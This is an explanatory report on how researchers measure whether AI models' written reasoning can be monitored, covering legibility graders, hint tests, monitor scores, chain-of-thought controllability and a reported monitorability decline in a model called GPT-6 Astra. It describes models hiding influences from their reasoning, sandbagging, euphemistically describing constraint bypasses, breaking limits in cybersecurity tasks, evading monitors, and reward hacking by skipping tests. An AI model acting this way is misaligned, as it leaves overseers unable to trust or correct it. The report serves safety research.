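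The grader doesn't deduct points for length, wrong turns, or passages that contradict the final answer, as long as the necessary steps are present. It also gives full coverage to a model that says it guessed on a multiple-choice question. A model could therefore work out the answer internally and claim to have guessed. Emmons and colleagues accept this loophole but advise developers to check that such claims are rare.

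They tested the grader in two stages. First, they took a clear and complete solution to a chemistry problem and damaged it by hand, either replacing the explanations with increasingly nonsensical language or deleting more and more of the derivation. They revised the prompt until the grader's scores matched their own, so this stage partly served to tune the grader.

Emmons and colleagues then automatically damaged many solutions to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and Humanity's Last Exam. Encoding the text, rewriting it in an invented language or replacing words with nonsense reduced legibility from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. Deleting paragraphs or an important step reduced coverage but often left legibility intact. These results are good evidence that the grader detects gross damage, but weaker evidence that it would detect subtler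 changes that training might produce. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know all the forms these changes could take.

They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade five models on four sets of hard problems, and repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility, Pro as grader | Coverage, Pro as grader | Legibility, Flash as grader | Coverage, Flash as grader |
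|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 |

Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences between models negligible. The grader's comments are more informative than the averages. They describe DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switching to Chinese, GPT-OSS giving some answers that its reasoning never mentioned, and Qwen3 appearing to guess at crucial steps while hiding it.

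These scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly rank models, but it could reveal a later decline, which is its main purpose. The second grader was meant to show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own writing. Both graders are Gemini models, so the comparison can't rule out a preference for the Gemini family's style.

The grader's ability also affects the coverage score, because a strong model may treat a step as too obvious to need writing down. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which three small models read the reasoning of other models and tried to tell correct solutions from faulty ones. Guessing would score 50%. When the researchers inserted errors into solutions to mathematics problems, two of the readers scored above 85% and the third scored 40%. On GPQA, all three scored between 51% and 57%, but they could barely answer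 the GPQA questions themselves, so their low scores are little evidence of how well the reasoning was written. The scores do show that a weaker reader may be unable to find mistakes in reasoning that is legible to a strong grader.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adapts the method, using the same prompts with a newer grader, GPT-5.6-Luna, and combining the scores as √(legibility × coverage). The complete German derivation would get √(0 × 4) = 0, and the line "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" would get √(4 × 2), or about 2.8. The paper compares coverage with the length of the reasoning, because a longer text has more chances to include a relevant step.

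Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish average legibility on the 0–4 scale, using a grader calibrated against human ratings. They report that Google DeepMind already publishes legibility results in line with this proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish evidence of legibility, but the three companies define it differently, so readers can't compare their results directly.

Neither score measures faithfulness, so a model could score 4 on both scales by writing a good argument for an answer it had already reached for some other reason.

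### Planting a hint

To catch such a model, researchers need to know something about what influenced its answer, so in a hint test they supply the influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

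In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint, then answered it again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. One hint only reordered the options, and a judge cannot easily look for mentions of that in the text. The other five were influential 10,276 times in total, and Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged them. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. The second searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

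| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
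| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Results for the professor hint depend heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. The keyword search counted any chain of thought that referred to what the professor believed, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Changing the judge also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under Sonnet but first under the other procedure.

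With Sonnet as judge, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A single percentage from a hint test therefore depends on the wording of the hints and the judge as well as the model. The variation between models is better established, since all 12 faced the same questions. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% with Sonnet as judge, and had little relation to model size.

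Human readers face the same ambiguity. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a person labelled 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts and agreed with the monitor on 88.3% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, the monitor reported an influence and the person did not. The monitor tended to count a detail as an influence when the model had noted it but, in the person's view, had then decided on the merits.

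Using a rough keyword search, Young also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so an auditor who couldn't read its reasoning would have seen no sign of the hint.

### What a missing hint proves

If a hint regularly changes a model's answers and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out something that affected those answers. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affected a loan decision. But the rest of the reasoning may still have affected the answer.

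Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any short account of it in words must omit something. They ran a hint test on three small models, and in every setting at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. They then applied other tests to the failures. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also retrained the models to forget individual reasoning steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

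These results show that some of the text, or the knowledge in it, affected the answer, but the text could still have been mostly scaffolding.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated up to 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. They reasoned that if models were omitting the hint only for brevity, more attempts should produce a mention. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at k = 16, but remained below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the suggested answer.

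The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). An auditor usually has only the chain of thought that accompanied the decision. The result supports the narrower claim that the model can sometimes report the hint, so repeated sampling may be useful in audits.

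Their most useful finding is that a hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a model told that a professor favours option B might look for arguments for B, then choose B because of them. Its chain of thought would include the arguments that affected its answer but not why it looked for them.

### Testing what a monitor can predict

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of 13 evaluations that use 24 environments. Each evaluation measures monitorability for one property of the model's behaviour.

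Intervention tests extend the hint design. Researchers change something in the model's environment and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor uses the reasoning to predict something about the model's behaviour that researchers can check independently. For example, they may be able to establish whether the model cheated on a coding task.

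The suite's main score is g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score is the true positive rate, which is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 bad cases and clears 80 of 100 good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the good cases. One that flags nothing also scores 0, even if bad cases are so rare that it is right 99% of the time. Flagging cases by tossing a coin gives 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is poor.

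The g-mean, or geometric mean, is the square root of this product. The monitor with a g-mean² of 0.72 has a g-mean of about 0.85, so readers need to check which version a paper reports. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which relates monitorability to CoT controllability, reports the g-mean for its intervention and outcome tests.

The score treats the two rates separately, so it doesn't depend on how common bad behaviour is. An auditor's workload does depend on this. Suppose the monitor in the example reviews 100,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. It catches 90 of them but also flags 19,980 harmless actions, so the auditor has to investigate more than 200 alarms for every real problem found.

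### Reading the reasoning instead of the actions

OpenAI compared monitors that could read a model's chain of thought with monitors given only its actions and final outputs. The monitors that could read the reasoning were substantially more effective in almost every setting. Increasing a monitor's reasoning effort also improved its score faster when it had the chain of thought, for example when it was monitoring OpenAI's o4-mini.

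The advantage varied. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, but monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether they can detect reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models Young tested also acknowledged the professor hint less often than hints about grading systems or stolen answers. The tests differ, but both results suggest that social influences are harder to detect than rule-breaking.

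OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. The model could still see its original reasoning when it answered. This generally improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from reading the chain of thought the model produced in response to the question, which revealed more than its answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

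Measured monitorability also depends on the quality of the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, larger monitors and those that reasoned for longer generally extracted more information from the same GPT-5 Thinking responses. Researchers can compare models by keeping the monitor fixed, as OpenAI did when it used its suite to study reinforcement learning and to compare small models that reason at length with larger ones. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses g-mean² but treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model under study.

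OpenAI acknowledges that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests. Monitors are also harder to test on better-behaved models, because these produce few examples of misbehaviour during an evaluation.

### Estimating how often an influence mattered

An intervention test has no list of bad cases to begin with. Suppose a model chooses option B in 30% of runs without a hint and 50% with one. Nobody can tell which of the hinted runs would have ended in B anyway, but the researchers can estimate a minimum share that the hint influenced:

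R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.40

Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates with and without the hint. The hint must have influenced at least 40 of every 100 B answers in the hinted runs. If the reasoning reveals this influence in only 10 of them, that is 10/40, or 25%, of the minimum. The true number could be higher, since the hint may also have affected runs that would have reached B without it.

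In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) used this method on problems where the hint was an ordinary fact. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to diagnose one of ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. The researchers removed one fact from the record and sampled chains of thought with and without it, taking at least 1,000 samples where they needed precise estimates. They also measured the model's probability of reaching the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, and separately scored the cases where that probability was below 1%.

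In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, yet the model almost never used it in its written reasoning. An entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24% and was also almost always missing from the reasoning. The model could not have reached these diagnoses first and justified them afterward, so a chain of thought can omit important influences even when the model needs it to reach the answer.

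Bürger and colleagues next tested how the influence reached the answer. They took reasoning the model had written without the fact, added the fact to the record, and had the model answer immediately from the old reasoning. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning without the model stating it, which fits Zaman and Srivastava's results.

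The models in the study had at most 31 billion parameters and did harmless tasks, so the rates may not apply to a larger model planning sabotage. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to the property in question, unless effects such as training pressure on the text prevent it, but they have not yet tested this.

They also leave the true negative rate out of their score because it depends on doubtful labels. A fact labelled uninfluential because it doesn't make the correct diagnosis more likely may still have affected other diagnoses, so a monitor that reports its influence may be right. But without the true negative rate, the score doesn't penalise false alarms, and a model could get a perfect score by calling every fact influential.

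### The April 2026 corrections

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the OpenAI suite's data sets and the code for calculating g-mean², but left out evaluations that used private or restricted data. It also corrected a flaw in how the original work had selected intervention cases.

The original analysis included every case in which the behaviour was more common with the intervention than without it. Each condition had only 30 runs, so chance alone could produce such a difference. If an intervention had no effect, about half of the estimates would still be above zero, and a monitor would score lower for failing to detect influences that didn't exist.

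Keeping only large effects doesn't solve the problem if researchers use the same runs to select cases and to score them. Suppose a model chooses the hinted answer half the time with or without the hint. With 30 runs in each condition, a conventional significance test would require an observed difference of about 25 percentage points. Any case that passed by chance would then be scored as having an effect at least that large, although its true effect is zero.

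Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a case qualifies and the other 40% to calculate its score. A case can still qualify because of a lucky result in the selection runs, but that result no longer inflates the score. Guan and colleagues report no score if fewer than 10% of the cases show a usable effect.

The correction changed one of the original findings. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, monitorability had appeared to fall late in a training run. With the new method, too few cases qualified after about step 600 to report a score. The researchers also found that many of the later wrong answers were not the ones the hint had suggested. The apparent decline came mainly from random errors that the original analysis had mistaken for sandbagging. The corrected results don't show whether monitorability fell or stayed high,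 because the model had stopped sandbagging often enough to measure it.

OpenAI applied the correction to its published results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. It said it would report the suite's results for future frontier reasoning models. Outside researchers can now run most of the tests.

### Why the measures disagree

According to Guan and colleagues, a model's reasoning may lack the information a monitor needs, or may contain it in a form the monitor can't understand. A legibility score detects only the second problem. In the thyroid task, a model might write a clear argument from the laboratory results to the correct diagnosis. A doctor could follow it and reach the same conclusion, so both legibility and coverage could be perfect, but she still couldn't learn from the text whether or how the patient's sex influenced the model's diagnosis.

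The same text might be very useful to a monitor checking whether the model had misread a laboratory result. Li and colleagues therefore propose that researchers state the property they want to oversee, the monitor they used, the cases they tested, and whether they tested or assumed that the text reflects the computation behind the behaviour. In their example of an AI tutor, one purpose requires the text to be faithful to the model's internal computation, while another requires only that a monitor can detect deference.

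Many monitors do not need a completely faithful chain of thought. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text omits a step, but a monitor that knows that fact can still follow the computation. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar argument about larger omissions. It treats the chain of thought as a tool that a model uses for memory and planning, and considers whether the text contains enough information for monitoring in practice.

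A monitor can still be useful when some of the reasoning is false. Suppose the loan software writes that it will refuse an applicant because of her postcode, then describes a debt calculation that it never performed. The description of the calculation is unfaithful, but a monitor checking for discrimination could still flag the decision because the reasoning mentions her postcode.

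## Has training for results made written reasoning harder to read?

An outcome reward lets a model write its reasoning in any form that leads to rewarded answers, and the translation networks showed how far language can drift under that freedom. Researchers have looked for similar drift in chains of thought since January 2025. Early reports suggested that it had begun, studies over the following year found little harm, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a substantial decline in its newest model. The model's reasoning had become shorter, and the model had become much better at changing it on instruction, but the reasoning had not turned into the gibberish that the early reports described.

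### Mixed languages and garbled text

The best-known early example came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, became much better at mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, it began with readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language.

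R1-Zero's reward did not favor one language. A model trained on both English and Chinese text can continue a calculation in either, and switching does little to hinder it because the same model processes the text it wrote. An auditor can have the Chinese translated, so language switching is a fairly mild loss of legibility. But it showed that outcome rewards alone would not keep reasoning in the form the developers wanted.

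Text that no translator could make sense of would be more serious. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported such text in several models, including R1. To test R1, Jose took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, removed the answer choices to make them harder, and sampled three responses to each. GPT-4o then scored every chain of thought for illegibility. R1 averaged 4.3, and many of its chains were complete gibberish.

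Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped the models. In one test, Jose generated 100 responses to each of 100 questions and compared their legibility with their accuracy. If illegible reasoning were simply a failure, the more legible responses should have been correct more often. Overall, there was very little correlation, although on many individual questions accuracy either rose or fell as legibility increased. Jose argued that the models got some use from text that people couldn't read. This result only weakly supports that claim, because a model that did the important computation in its activations would produce it too.

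The R1 scores depended on which company ran the model. R1 is openly available, so many companies host it, and Jose's requests had gone to one called Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using another company, Novita.

| | Jose's run (Targon) | Repeat run (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
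| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision did not explain the difference. On the questions where Targon's chains had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. The most likely explanation is that something in Targon's setup was damaging the model, which produced gibberish as a result. DeepSeek itself no longer offered R1, so nostalgebraist could not compare either company with an official version.

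Jose accepted most of this criticism and agreed that the paper did not support some of its claims. Other readers had also told Jose that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow. But Jose pointed out that garbled text might still help a model, even if readable text would help it more. Nostalgebraist agreed, having claimed only that the gibberish was no better than readable reasoning. Jose's point still matters to auditors, because a model that can make any use of text they cannot read may be able to do some of its work without their seeing it.

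The repeat run agrees with Emmons and colleagues, who graded R1's reasoning as almost perfectly legible. Their result is only partly independent support, because they graded only chains of thought that led to correct answers. Their method would have excluded 42 of the 60 most garbled chains in Jose's data, because those led to wrong answers.

### A year of mostly reassuring results

In December 2025, OpenAI used its monitorability suite to track frontier models' monitorability during RL. It found no material loss overall at the scale of training it was then using. On some tasks, the models' reasoning became shorter during training and monitorability fell, which agrees with the suite's broader finding that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. The April 2026 correction removed the evidence for an apparent decline in the sandbagging test.

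Other researchers had noticed that monitorability often rises early in outcome-based training and then levels off or falls. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* investigates when this happens. The researchers trained two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format. They varied the training data, using mathematics, code, science, and instruction following, in which the model must meet explicit requirements in the prompt. They measured monitorability mainly with hint tests scored by g-mean², on which a coin toss would score 0.25.

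The table below averages the two models. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 training steps minus the starting score. The late gain is any further change from that peak, up to step 800.

| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
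| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because picking the best of several noisy scores makes any change look larger. The results also differed by kind of training data. Training the larger model on science alone reduced its monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on code and in the sandbagging test. Training on instruction following helped even when it came late. After the larger model had trained on everything else, 600 more steps of instruction following raised its peak score from 0.54 to 0.64. The smaller model's peak rose from 0.42 to 0.57.

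Capability did not explain these gains. Better task performance went with higher monitorability in some subjects and lower in others, and the pattern differed between the two models. The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. When the researchers trained the smaller model on mathematics problems that it had solved in at most 8 of 16 attempts, its average monitorability reached only 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easier problems. They suspect that the model earned too few rewards on the hard problems to settle into a consistent way of reasoning.

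In the analysis of the models' internal behaviour, monitorability tended to be higher when a model's responses were more predictable. On medical questions, the smaller model's scores had a correlation of about −0.82 with entropy, a measure of how varied its responses were. Training may therefore have narrowed the models to a few reasoning patterns that a monitor could follow, without making them any more open about what influenced them. That would make the "free gift" less valuable than it seemed.

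The scores also rose as the models paid more attention to the prompt, and tended to be lower when they paid more attention to their reasoning while writing the answer. The hint is part of the prompt in these tests, so a model that attends closely to the prompt might mention the hint more often without relying more on its written reasoning. To check for this, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and recorded whether the final answer changed too. For the larger model, versions that did well on this test generally also had high monitorability scores, but the relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

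A model could also undermine monitoring by deliberately changing its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that measure how well models can control their chains of thought (CoT). Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a word that the problem would normally require. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

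The 13 reasoning models that OpenAI tested did badly. The lowest score was 0.1%, and no current frontier model scored above 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models complied between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time when the instruction applied to their final output, so they could usually understand what the user wanted. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then used it four more times.

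Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but the effect weakened at the largest sizes. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold while researchers trained OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, with RL on mathematics. OpenAI found that telling models about a monitor increased their control only slightly, and The Decoder puts the increase at up to four percentage points.

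On this evidence, outcome-based RL seemed to help by making models less able to disguise their reasoning. But RL on mathematics often makes a model write more, and long chains of thought are harder to control because the model has more chances to make a mistake. Some of the tenfold fall may therefore have come from length alone. OpenAI also cautioned that following a user's instruction about lowercase letters is only a proxy for hiding a harmful plan, and that it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low.

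### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

It soon rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, compares Astra with two earlier models on CoT-Control. Because length affects the score so much, OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied with 60.9% of the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking with 1.7%.

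Astra's advantage held across all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI used. Control was already increasing before Astra, since Sol's score was more than nine times that of GPT-5.5 Thinking. These scores are not comparable with the 0.3% that The Decoder reports for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which applies to chains of 10,000 characters, or very roughly 2,500 tokens.

In one of OpenAI's examples of the change, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating uppercase and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether and how to follow the rule, then reasoned normally. Sol switched mostly to symbols but still did not comply. Astra wrote out a real derivation in alternating letters from the first word. All three got the right answer.

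In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked it to match a historical official's nickname with a name. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. This is more worrying for an auditor than the first example, because the description is easy to read but has nothing to do with the answer. The alternating letters in the first example were strange but still legible, and the derivation was there to check. However, recalling a name takes little reasoning, and OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra cannot yet hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

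Controllability measures what a model can do when asked. OpenAI also ran its monitorability suite without asking Astra to change or hide anything, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. For most reasoning lengths, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol, both when it read only the chain of thought and when it also read the actions and outputs. Using Sol as the monitor may have favoured Sol's reasoning if models read their own style more easily, but this would not explain evidence that was missing from Astra's text altogether.

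Most of the decline came from missing evidence. OpenAI found that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than Sol, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and that more of them were empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. At the medium reasoning setting, where Astra wrote much less than Sol, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

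Comparing chains of thought of equal length helps researchers find the cause of a decline, but an auditor has only what the model writes in actual use. If a bank runs a model at its medium setting and the chain of thought is blank, knowing that a longer one would have been informative doesn't help the auditor.

Length did not fully explain the difference, since Astra remained less monitorable than Sol on two tests even when it wrote as much. One test used health questions in which the patient gave an opinion. The opinion changed how often Astra chose each answer, but in its reasoning Astra appeared to argue for the answer independently of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues had found the same pattern in their thyroid task.

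In coding tasks that no model could complete honestly, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code modularisation. OpenAI called Astra's descriptions mildly euphemistic and consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment. Part of the difference in scores also came from the monitor's threshold for classifying behaviour as suspicious. A monitor that looks for admissions will miss euphemisms even when the text describes the action accurately, so a better monitor might recover some of this loss.

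Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions and final outputs alone. On two tests, this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted influence more often. On two others, OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the monitor misjudging Sol. The improvement did not make up for Astra's weaker reasoning, since the monitor that saw everything still did worse overall on Astra than on Sol.

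In many cases, a monitor could still have learned something important from reading Astra's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with limits on which systems it could attack. The institute examined runs that were more likely to lead Astra outside those limits. In these runs, Astra always considered the limits in its reasoning, though it often went on to break them. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, found that Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

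OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors when told to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better in some tests.

### Why monitorability fell

Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to the models becoming more intelligent, not to changes in their architecture. On this view, a more capable network can do more work each time it processes a token, so it needs to write fewer intermediate steps, and for simpler calculations it might write none. This fits the finding that most of the lost monitorability came from short or empty chains of thought. OpenAI also reports that controllability rose together with no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any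 reasoning.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, gave this explanation more support in November. They studied how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which they used as proxies for monitorability. They found that base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

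perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity during pretraining. If the finding holds, better pretraining will tend to reduce models' need for written reasoning and so make chains of thought less useful to monitors, even when nobody intends it.

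The relevant capability seems to be how much a model can do without writing, which need not rise in step with its scores on ordinary benchmarks. The small models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* became more capable during training without a consistent change in monitorability. GPT-5.4 Thinking was a strong model but had almost no control over long chains of thought.

A model's architecture can also make its reasoning harder to read. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique which improved Astra's performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that the technique, known as recurrent depth, lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. More of the model's work can therefore happen without being written down.

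In September, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the difference in controllability. In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Both can be true, because they concern different properties. But Astra's monitorability fell mostly because it wrote less, and a model can write less if it can do more without writing. Architecture may therefore have contributed to the larger part of the decline in monitorability even if it had no effect on controllability. Korbak's contrast between intelligence and architecture would then be too sharp, since the same change could have made the model more capable and its reasoning less visible.

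The timing also helps separate the explanations. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability increased especially during RL, which had not happened with its earlier models. A model's architecture and pretraining data are normally settled before RL begins, so neither would explain the increase on its own, although either could affect what the model learns during RL. If recurrent depth was new in Astra, as the press reports suggest, it also cannot explain the earlier increase from 1.7% to 16.1%. Pachocki and colleagues also found that RL can increase controllability.

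In OLMo-3, by contrast, controllability collapsed under RL. That run used a small model and only mathematics problems, so the result may not apply to a frontier model that learns from many kinds of task. One possible explanation is that a model rewarded for following detailed instructions about its answers learns to apply the same skill to its reasoning. If this guess is right, developers would face an awkward choice, because instruction-following training also improved monitorability the most in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*.

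*astra is hard to monitor*, a critical response to the system card, objects that OpenAI's explanation leaves out changes in pretraining data, which may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. A model could learn from such text that someone reads its reasoning, and perhaps what the reader looks for. The perplexity finding doesn't test this idea, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, whatever the text is about. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with those descriptions in its pretraining data and one without.

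Pachocki and colleagues found that model-generated data can increase controllability. Developers train new models on text written by existing ones, so a habit that appears in one generation could pass to the next without being rewarded. This might help explain why controllability rose over successive models, but would not by itself explain why Astra's rose during RL.

There is some experimental evidence that training documents can reduce monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* includes a model whose developers deliberately made its chain of thought less monitorable by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. They wanted to see whether later training could restore monitorability, and it partly did. This shows that the data explanation is possible, but not that it applies to Astra.

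Developers might also have influenced the chain of thought by accident. If a grader sees both the chain of thought and the final answer, a reward meant only for the answer can also depend on the reasoning, and the model may learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training included no significant direct grading of its chain of thought. This makes the most obvious kind of accident less likely, though outsiders have to rely on the company's own check of its training.

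Pressure to be brief is harder to rule out. Long reasoning costs money and makes users wait. In its account of the November study, the Russian business magazine Инк lists the drive to reduce computing costs among the causes of declining transparency. A developer could reward shorter responses without judging the content of the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also includes a model that became less monitorable after training to compress its chain of thought. Astra's decline came mainly from shorter text, but greater no-CoT capability would also have shortened it. Length alone therefore cannot show whether a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning or has learned to use fewer words.

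The November study also does not establish how closely its proxies track the danger. According to Инк, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that the results together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up to be more intelligent. The connection is fairly direct for no-CoT capability, since a monitor cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down. Whether controllability is also a danger depends on whether a model that can change its reasoning when a user asks would also do so for reasons of its own.

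## What happens when the reasoning text is itself rewarded or penalised?

A model may change its reasoning if training has rewarded it for doing so. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this directly in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model with RL on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests. The model found two ways to get the reward without solving the problem. It could end the program early with a success signal, or raise an error that made the testing software skip the tests.

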